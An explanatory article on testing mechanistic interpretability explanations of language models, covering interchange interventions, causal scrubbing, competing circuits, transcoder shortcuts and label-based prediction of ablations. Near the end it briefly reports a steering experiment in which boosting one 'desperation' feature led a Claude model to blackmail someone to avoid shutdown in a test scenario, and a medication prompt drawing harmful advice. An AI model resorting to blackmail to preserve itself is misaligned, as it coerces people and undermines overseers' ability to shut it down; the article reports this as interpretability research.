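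Swaps that shouldn't change the answer can raise the score even if the network never uses the supernode. On these prompts, an unused supernode would still score 3/9, or 33%. With one prompt for each of the fifty states, it would score only 2%. But for a variable that determines a yes-or-no answer, about half of all swaps leave the predicted answer unchanged, so a useless node could score around 50%. Leaving out the swaps that shouldn't change anything makes the score easier to interpret.

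The two failures also mean different things. "Illinois" fits the promoter reading of the label, whereas the unchanged "Springfield" suggests that the network did not use the inserted activations, perhaps because it used another route from "Chicago". Both failures score zero, so the table of answers is more useful than the score for correcting the account.

A network can give the right output on every input and still fail some of these tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs. The hypothesis has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the causal model's in six of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

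IIA can expose a wrong label if the correct label predicts a different answer, as with the detector and promoter readings of "Texas". It can miss a wrong label that describes another step in the same chain, because swapping the city, the state or the final answer leads to the same prediction.

Swapping two variables at once can reveal a wrong link in the hypothesis. If a researcher runs the Dallas prompt with the city activations from a Chicago prompt and the state activations from an Oakland prompt, and the model outputs "Springfield" instead of "Sacramento", it probably has a shortcut from city to answer.

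Omissions are harder to catch this way. Everything outside the swapped components keeps its normal activation from the base prompt, so components missing from the hypothesis still affect the output, and a badly incomplete hypothesis can score 100%. The score also covers only the prompts in the set, and an average can hide that all the failures involve the same few states.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines recursive interchange interventions, in which a researcher copies an activation from a run that already contains other swaps. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had earlier built a complete test from a similar idea. Redwood wanted a single number for a whole explanation.

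The hypothesis consists of a graph *G* of the network's computation, a smaller graph *I* (the interpretation) whose nodes compute things a person can understand, and a correspondence that assigns every node of *I* to a node of *G*. Every arrow in *I* must also exist in *G*. The correspondence only pairs up nodes and doesn't translate activations into values, as the alignment map in causal abstraction does. The algorithm then checks whether inputs that are equivalent for a node of *I* are also interchangeable for the corresponding node of *G*.

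Suppose that the dataset asks for the state capital for several cities in each state, and that the hypothesis is the chain from city to state to answer. One round of scrubbing works like this:

1. Draw a reference prompt at random, say Dallas. The output will be scored against "Austin".
2. Start at the output node and look at what feeds into it. The only input the hypothesis names is the answer supernode, so draw another prompt with the same answer, say Houston.
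3. Take everything else that feeds into the output from a completely random prompt, say Oakland. If the hypothesis is right, none of it matters.
4. Rebuild the answer supernode's activation instead of copying it from the Houston run. Its important input is the state, so draw another prompt with the same state, say El Paso, and take its remaining inputs from another random prompt, say Miami.
5. Rebuild the state in the same way, from a prompt with the same city as the El Paso prompt, and continue back to the input text.
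6. Compute the output from this patchwork, score it, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still tend to answer "Austin", even though none of the substituted activations came from the Dallas prompt. If "capital" features matter and the hypothesis omits them, their activations will come from random prompts. This won't affect accuracy if every prompt asks for a capital, but if the dataset also asked for each state's largest city, the model would answer less accurately, which would reveal the omission.

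Redwood Research resamples a component's activations from other inputs because calling a component unimportant usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network could do without any activation there. Setting the activation to zero or to its average may put the network in a state it never normally enters, and it removes variation that later layers may depend on. Using activations from random inputs keeps the usual range of values and breaks only their connection to the right answer.

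The result is a share of performance retained. With *L* for the loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, it is

retained = (*L*(random) − *L*(scrubbed)) / (*L*(random) − *L*(model))

where *L*(model) is the loss of the intact network and *L*(random) is the loss under some baseline that the researcher chooses. The share can be negative or exceed 100%.

### Parentheses and induction

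Redwood's researchers first tried the method on a small three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They believed they already understood this model. In their account, two attention heads (1.0 and 2.0, numbered by layer and position) check that the string opens with "(" and contains equal numbers of "(" and ")". A third head, 2.1, checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information.

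| Hypothesis | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| What the three heads compute, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| What the three heads compute, plus how head 2.1 gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each extra claim allows more replacements. Testing the full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run.

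The 72% score depends heavily on the baseline, *L*(random), which is the loss after shuffling the right answers. This loss is very high for a network that is confident about nearly everything. The scrubbed network that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22, whereas a model that ignored the string and always gave the same well-chosen probability would have a loss of only 0.57. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful because it has to account for the network's confident guesses, but the score doesn't mean they had explained 72% of the mechanism.

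An earlier version of the account mislabeled heads 1.0 and 2.0 as checking only for equal numbers of "(" and ")", omitting the check that the string opens with "(". When tested without any claims about where the heads get their information, this version scored 88%, and correcting the label raised the score to 93%. The incorrect label was accurate for most strings, so it lowered the score by only five points, and nobody could have detected the error from the 88% alone.

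The second experiment tested a well-known account of induction, the ability to continue an earlier pattern, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, attributes induction to two attention heads working together. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, so the first "Sally" is marked as following "Aunt". An induction head at the later "Aunt" finds that mark and copies "Sally" to the output.

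The account needs to explain an attention head's three inputs. The query determines what the head looks for, the keys determine what it can find at each position, and the values are what it copies. In the simple account, queries and values come directly from the tokens, and keys come from the previous-token head. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests these claims in a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLP layers. Scores are given on a scale where 0% is the model's performance when the induction heads read an unrelated text and 100% is the intact model's performance.

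| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as looking only at the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

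The simple account is partly right but leaves out most of what makes the heads useful in this model. The method also proved useful for research, because after each low score the researchers went back to the attention patterns and found another source of information. They preferred the last version to the one that scored 91% because it makes a more specific claim about what the first-layer heads do.

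These hypotheses are only about which routes carry relevant information. Every node in the interpretation simply passes on what it receives, so the experiment tested for omissions and wrong links but hardly tested any labels.

The indirect-object circuit also scores lower under causal scrubbing. Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, scrubbed everything outside it and found that 50% of the logit difference remained. A stricter version, which also restricted the paths through MLP layers, retained 22%. The original test, which replaced the missing components' activations with averages, had retained 87%. Variengien thinks the scrubbing scores are lower because resampling is more destructive here and because scrubbing tests paths as well as components. The scores varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. He came to think less of the explanation,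 but not enough to abandon it.

### What causal scrubbing misses

The method can detect all four kinds of fault to some extent. It can reveal omissions and wrong links because it resamples whatever the account treats as irrelevant. It can reveal a wrong label if the dataset contains inputs on which the label doesn't match the node's real function, and an overly broad claim if the dataset includes cases where the claim fails. Redwood Research lists several ways a false hypothesis can still pass.

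Many of causal scrubbing's limitations come from the data. If two properties always occur together, a researcher can mistake a detector for one for a detector for the other without lowering the explanation's score. The method also needs different inputs that share a property exactly. If the Dallas dataset contained just one city per state, the only prompt with the same state as Dallas would be the Dallas prompt itself, so swapping activations would not test the "Texas" label. Continuous quantities are difficult for a related reason, because the algorithm does not swap activations whose values are merely close. Redwood's researchers call this inconsistent, since they require exact agreement in the inputs but accept imperfect performance in the result.

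Errors can also cancel. Some attention heads in the indirect-object circuit lower the logit of the correct name, presumably to limit the name movers' effect when copying would be a mistake. When copying is correct, these heads only reduce performance. Suppose the name movers contribute +8 to the logit difference, the opposing heads −3, and some undiscovered route +3, for a total of 8. An account that mentions only the name movers also predicts 8, so it retains 100% of the performance even though it misses two mechanisms.

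Scrubbing can improve performance by accident. When two activations vary together, drawing them from separate inputs makes their errors partly average out. This happened in the parentheses task, where one hypothesis about head 2.1 retained 77% of performance and a more specific version retained 84%, although the extra replacements should have lowered the score. The researchers concluded that the gain was not legitimate. It was larger than the five points they had gained by correcting a real label error, so a small rise in the score is poor evidence that a label has improved.

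To address this, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add true details to the hypothesis, such as the opposing heads or the fact that two activations belong together. If an addition changes the score substantially, the original hypothesis left out something important. The researchers had not fully worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways. Scrubbing can also require a lot of computation, since the algorithm may visit a node once for every path to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

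Even a correctly computed score is hard to interpret. One of the authors later wrote that he had been substantially mistaken in thinking he understood what it meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he couldn't tell whether a lower score meant that an explanation was mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. In a later review, he wrote that the results were part of the reason the team gave up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that an account of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing, so low scores are not inevitable. The author suggested using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

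## Why a passing score does not settle which explanation is true

Two contradictory accounts of a circuit can both score 100% on interchange interventions. A test compares an account with the network on a particular set of inputs and interventions, and more than one account can agree with the network on all of them. Some of these accounts are incompatible because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If incompatible accounts both pass, passing doesn't show which one is true.

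The first premise holds for any test anyone can run. The other two depend on the network and the test, so they need evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Its network has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some of the nodes and fixes the others at 0.

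| | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, with *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, with *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *A* only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest doesn't help, because *A* and *B* tie for smallest, and it would rule out the third circuit, the only one that still matches the network under both interventions. Adding interventions can only shorten the list of explanations that pass perfectly.

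### Two subcircuits of one small network

A series of blog posts called "Which Circuit is it?" tries to pick out the right subcircuit in a slightly larger network, which has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. The researchers then ran further tests on the two leading candidates, numbers 34 and 44. The last two tests in the table come from the fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*.

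| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the inputs | no meaningful difference |
| Use much larger inputs, such as 10 in place of 1 | no clear winner |
| Change a neuron inside the subcircuit, within its normal range | 34 follows the full network slightly better |
| Change the same neuron far beyond its normal range | most subcircuits pass |
| Change a neuron outside the subcircuit, within its normal range | both pass |
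| Change the same outside neuron far beyond its normal range | both fail |
| Copy the subcircuit's activations between two inputs | both score perfectly |
| Copy the activations of everything outside it | 34 scores highest |

The deciding evidence came from the part of the network that the explanation leaves out, but the researchers could only determine which neurons to keep. Several versions of subcircuit 34 with different connections between the same neurons got identical scores.

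### How many explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, listed every subcircuit, and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

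Starting from the algorithm didn't remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues searched the same network for places where each of two different XOR algorithms might run. They found 159 alignment maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignment maps rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

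These experiments show non-uniqueness by listing every circuit in tiny networks, which nobody can do for a language model. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. For large models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible sets of edges grows so quickly with model size that some very different sets must produce nearly the same final vector. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between those vectors doesn't change the prediction.

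How often this happens in practice is less certain. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of the neuron groups that a researcher would present as the explanation, in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. An explanation of a high-confidence answer like "Austin" may therefore have fewer alternatives than the XOR counts suggest.

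### Alignment maps that fit anything

A flexible alignment map makes the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
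- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If a layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover that input and calculate any variable the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can then produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, we learn nothing from the match about how the network computes its answer.

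The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of open language models. Their algorithm checks the order of the names and picks one based on that order. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that can't do the task.

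These maps did poorly when the test sentences used names absent from their training data, so testing on new names catches this kind of false match, at least here. A more common remedy is to allow only linear maps, which treat a variable as a set of directions in the activations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model. The restriction also seemed to have little downside in 2025, when Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks sometimes store information that way, and a linear map would miss it.

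Linear maps can also create a match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman. Nothing later in the model reads this neuron, so it can't affect the output. Call its value *g*, and call the model's position along its real singular–plural direction *n*. Now suppose the alignment map reads the diagonal between the two:

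*z* = (*g* + *n*) / √2

Two singular sentences begin "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". They have the same *n*, but their values of *z* differ by 2/√2 = √2. Copying *z* from the second sentence into the first moves the activations by √2 along the diagonal, which adds 1 to *g* and 1 to *n*. The later layers respond only to the change in *n*. If the shift is large enough, the model continues with "are" instead of "is", and the test appears to confirm that gender controls the number of the verb.

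Searches limited to linear maps found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Sutter, Yao and their co-authors conclude that a feature must match an algorithm under intervention to be faithful, but that matching alone is not sufficient.

Both papers study maps that a search has tuned to pass the test, so a written explanation whose author fixed the labels before any swap is less exposed to this problem. But the author still had to choose a graph, which usually means relying on another score.

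### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Automated discovery methods search for circuits with high faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the higher-scoring of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. Their main score measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's when the researcher replaces every signal from outside the circuit. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher score matched the full model's answers less often.

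The experiments used four circuit discovery methods on tasks in pretrained language models, including identifying indirect objects and predicting later years. The table shows the share of pairs that the score misranked for each way of replacing signals from outside the circuit.

| Discovery method | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
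| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A coin toss would misrank about half the pairs, or somewhat fewer because some pairs tie. When the score uses signals from another prompt, it is useful but far from reliable, and its mistakes are usually small. In misranked pairs, the circuit it favoured matched the full model's answers only about one or two percentage points less often than the other circuit did. When the score uses zeros, it is not much better than a coin toss.

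A false circuit can also score higher than the true one. In a small model built to contain a known mechanism, Geng and colleagues swapped some of the true circuit's connections for others. With zeros as replacement values, the altered circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons, although in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

In this study, a circuit is worse if it reproduces fewer of the model's answers, even if it is closer to the published circuit. On the task of completing Python documentation, the published circuit matched only 34% of the model's answers, and circuits from three of the four discovery methods did better on average. Geng and colleagues' benchmark may also favour scores that replace signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, because it makes the same replacement when measuring performance on the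 new prompts. The benchmark compares final answers, whereas the score compares whole probability distributions, so the two can disagree for harmless reasons.

Geng and colleagues blame many of the mistakes on the replaced signals, because a circuit's components normally rely on input from outside the circuit. They restored some of the original outside signals for 100 misranked pairs, leaving both circuits in each pair unchanged. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and confirmed the successful ones on separate prompts. The result shows that the rankings depend on context, but researchers can't use it to predict which signals to restore.

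### Different circuits, one mechanism

The third premise, that some of the passing accounts are incompatible, may not hold for two circuits with different edges, because both may be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence of this in a task where a model must continue repeated text.

Researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five sets in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. ACDC finds a circuit by removing the edges that have the least effect on the output. Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences would normally suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens by separate mechanisms.

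Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other bands. Edges found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common tokens also worked. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different edges, so much of the variation came from the discovery method.

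To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the separation in the six models that used separate components for each rule. But the tests could have missed very small differences between bands, and they didn't cover specialisation among individual features or token positions.

A language model asked to label one of the rare-token circuits could easily describe some edges as "handles rare words", and that label would be wrong even though the circuit would pass a faithfulness test. A common scoring method makes such a mistake harder to notice because it keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections the circuit leaves out. This raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

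Differing circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits did not function alike. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they varied different things, but they mean researchers have to test whether two circuits are equivalent.

### Right labels on the wrong graph

Attribution graphs add a further difficulty because they trace features through a substitute model, in which a dictionary replaces the MLP layers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that many algorithms can produce the same result, as different sorting methods do, so the substitute may reach the right output by a different mechanism. Every label could then be correct for the substitute even if the explanation is false for the original model.

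The dictionary behind the Haiku graphs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can write directly to all later layers. It saves the graph from repeating the same feature at every layer, but it also makes it possible to skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a case study from February 2026, demonstrates this in a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

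(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

in two steps. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which *a* can differ from *b* or *c* from *d*. One neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs and responds only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features. None of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. An annotator could label all eight correctly and still wrongly conclude that the network looks up the answer in a single step. In the real network, cutting the link between the two layers destroys the computation. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, recovered both steps.

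The training objective encourages this shortcut. It penalises active features to keep the graph simple, but adds little extra penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty for one feature writing to *N* layers grows roughly as √*N*, whereas using a separate feature for each layer would add a penalty of about *N*.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version was roughly even. The researchers also compared the two versions' graphs of Gemma-2-2B completing a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included a group of features for lists of present-tense verbs, and weakening that group changed the answer to "selling". The same features had a similar effect in an invented licence.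 The cross-layer graph had no equivalent group and traced the answer mostly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text. The steering results favour the per-layer graph, but it could still be the misleading one because nobody knows the true mechanism.

In the Dallas example, the California swap worked as predicted, so the transcoder did not skip the Texas step. The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a cross-layer transcoder might add that kind of arrow.

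### More interventions, or more than one explanation

When several explanations pass, the most direct response is to test a wider range of interventions. This worked in the example with nodes *A* and *B*, where the researchers knew which interventions would separate the candidates. In a language model, however, a backup route may become active only in certain contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem. More tests of the same kind may not help, as with subcircuits 34 and 44, which stayed tied through many tests.

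The alternative is to accept a class of explanations and report all of them. For the two-node network tested only on ordinary inputs, this means reporting that either node is enough and that the data don't show which one the network needs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly allows that a network and a simpler causal model may have several valid alignments, and compares circuits using more abstract representations of them.

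Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model might likewise be equally content with several explanations of a circuit. The comparison with mechanics holds only if the explanations agree in every situation that person cares about. Subcircuits 34 and 44 agreed on every ordinary input but disagreed under intervention, so a user who planned to edit the network would need to know which one was right.

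Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, which would leave an annotator with fewer accidental edges to explain. But repetition can't remove a bias that every run shares. If the training penalty favours shortcuts, ten cross-layer transcoders trained on the same network may all skip the same step.

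## Predicting the effects of interventions from the words alone

A tester can also leave the account in prose and give it to a reader, usually a language model. The reader is then given a description of an intervention, such as "set the *capital* supernode to zero on the Dallas prompt", and predicts what the network will output. The tester runs the intervention and checks the prediction. The score is the share of correct predictions over many interventions the reader has not seen before, or the correlation between predicted and actual values if the predictions are numbers.

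Formal tests can be run without a reader, but they score equations that somebody derived from the text. A reader's predictions depend on the text itself, so vague wording lowers the score. For example, someone who knows only that "the model looks up the answer in stages" has no reason to predict "Texas" rather than "Albany" when the *capital* supernode is turned off.

Researchers call this property of an explanation simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader first sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. In most of this work, researchers alter the input text. A circuit explanation describes the inside of the network, so its reader should also be able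 to predict the effect of altering the activations. The studies below each cover part of that test.

### From activity to effects

The simulator scores mentioned earlier come from a method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. One language model, the explainer, reads texts along with a neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description of the neuron. A second, the simulator, predicts the activations from that description. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

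In *ADAG*, published in April 2026, Arora and colleagues extended the method to a node's effect on the output. For each neuron they compute two quantities:

input attribution of token *i* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*m* / ∂*x*ᵢ

output contribution to answer *j* = *m* × ∂*y*ⱼ / ∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activation, *x*ᵢ is the vector for input token *i*, and *y*ⱼ is the model's score for a possible next token *j*. A supernode's values are averages over its neurons. On the output side, the explainer, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads prompts with several possible next tokens, each with a contribution rescaled to an integer from −10 (suppresses) to 10 (promotes), and writes a description. The same model then acts as simulator and predicts these integers from the description alone.

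Arora and colleagues tested this on the eight hand-made supernodes for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Working from the same evidence, an expert wrote one set of descriptions and language models wrote the other.

| Supernode | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| say a capital | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
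| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The two authors tie on inputs, and the model does clearly better on outputs. But the comparison favours the model, because its score is the best of 20 attempts at each description, and going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the input scores substantially. The simulator also worked on prompts that the explainer had already seen, so a high correlation shows that a description summarises those prompts well, but not that it would hold for new ones.

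The targets are also gradient estimates rather than the results of interventions. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and each extra unit of activation adds 1.5 to the score for "Austin". Its contribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so setting the neuron to zero should lower the score by 3 if the slope stays at 1.5 all the way down. The calculation also holds attention patterns fixed and treats the network's nonlinear steps as constant multipliers. In a real ablation, the later layers respond to the change, and other neurons may compensate for the loss.

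### What the ablations did

Arora and colleagues ablated groups that their pipeline had formed and labelled automatically, and the three results below fit the labels. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group "Dallas Texas" to zero cut this to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Setting "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Removing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

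But Arora and colleagues compared the labels with the results afterwards and did not ask a reader to predict anything. The labels would have helped a reader little in predicting the top answer. Of the 25 groups they list for this prompt, only one changed the answer when ablated, so a reader who always predicted "Austin" would have been right 24 times. For the sum 18 + 24, the answer stayed 42 whichever group they removed or doubled.

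Some of the other results would have surprised a reader of the labels. Removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1% on the Sacramento question, compared with 93% or 94% after most of the other ablations, although by analogy with "Dallas Texas" it should have done a lot of damage. In Qwen3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, removing the group "Sacramento S-capitals" cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%, even though the label sounds irrelevant to Dallas. Arora and colleagues describe this group as a broad one for capitals, which would have been a better label for predicting the ablation's effect.

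The labels did worse on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a hurried user has five pills left and cannot remember which to take next. Without any intervention, Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 28% of Llama's replies as harmful. The "expected" column below gives the effect predicted by a plain reading of each label, and the other columns come from 50 replies per condition.

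| Label of the group | Expected if removed | Harmful replies, removed | Harmful replies, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | more harm | 88% | 20% |
| cautious medication hedging | more harm | 54% | 26% |
| safety refusal trigger | more harm | 28% | 66% |
| medication safety deflection | more harm | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | less harm | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their labels suggest. However, removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled them, both the opposite of what a reader would predict from the labels. The labels are short and condensed from separate descriptions of inputs and outputs. A reader with the full descriptions might do better, but people will reason from the short labels because those are what diagrams usually show.

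### Two features for "green"

Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* directly tests whether a language model can predict which intervention will work. It starts with a prompt that asks for the colour of grass in one word. Two features active on this prompt, A and B, look almost the same. Both respond to the word "green", mostly in code, promote tokens related to green, and sit in similar middle layers. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A did not change it.

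The difference shows up in the later features that each one connects to. Anthropic ranked these by connection strength, weighted by how often each later feature is active together with the earlier one. Feature A connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours, and feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggests that feature A should matter when the question is about codes. When asked for the hex value of green, the model normally answers 00FF00, but with feature A inhibited it answered 0000FF, which is blue.

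To see whether this generalises, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but inhibiting only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that one. The score is the normalised rank of the right feature:

normalised rank = (predicted rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

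A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5. Opus ranked each group several times, with the right feature in each position twice, so favouring the first candidate could not improve its score. The last column gives the score as an average rank in a group of four, where guessing would average 2.5.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Normalised rank | Average place among four |
|---|---|---|
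| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 | 2.4 |
| Texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 | 2.3 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.1 |
| Texts, promoted tokens and downstream features | 0.355 | 2.1 |

Opus did barely better than chance when given only the activating texts. This is partly because Anthropic chose features that are hard to distinguish using these texts, which may be more useful for ordinary features. Opus did better with the full set of evidence, but its score was still less than a third of the way from chance to perfect.

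Ten groups is a small sample. If the right feature moved from last place to first in one of them, the average would fall by 0.1, about the whole improvement from 0.457 to 0.355. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The ranking task is easier than the full test because Opus only had to pick the feature that had an effect, not predict the new answer. Opus also read the raw evidence about each feature instead of a finished explanation.

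The result does point to a weakness in how people write labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network need not use a feature that someone has described well. An annotator working from activating texts will often give feature A and feature B the same label, so no reader could predict their different effects from it. Adding a node's connections to its label would be an easy fix, and an attribution graph already contains much of that information for the prompt in question.

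Anthropic tried the same approach on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. When the researchers strengthened the candidate features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail.

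### Models trained to predict patching

Predicting the new answer is harder, and untrained models are bad at it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) describes fine-tuning models to make this prediction for activation patching. In one example, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" with a country from a short list. The researchers replace its activations at one token, across a block of layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the answer changes and what it becomes.

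The target model is Qwen3-8B. The predictor receives the Paris text, the token, the layers and the inserted activation itself, which replaces a word in the predictor's input. It has to write either that the target's output would stay the same or that it would change to a particular country. In most of the raw cases the output stays the same, so Li and colleagues balanced the data to stop the predictor from succeeding by always predicting no change.

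| Predictor | Entire prediction correct | Resulting answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the inserted activation | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 18.8% |

Li and colleagues found that Qwen predicts itself better than Llama does, and that the same pattern holds with Llama as the target. They take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

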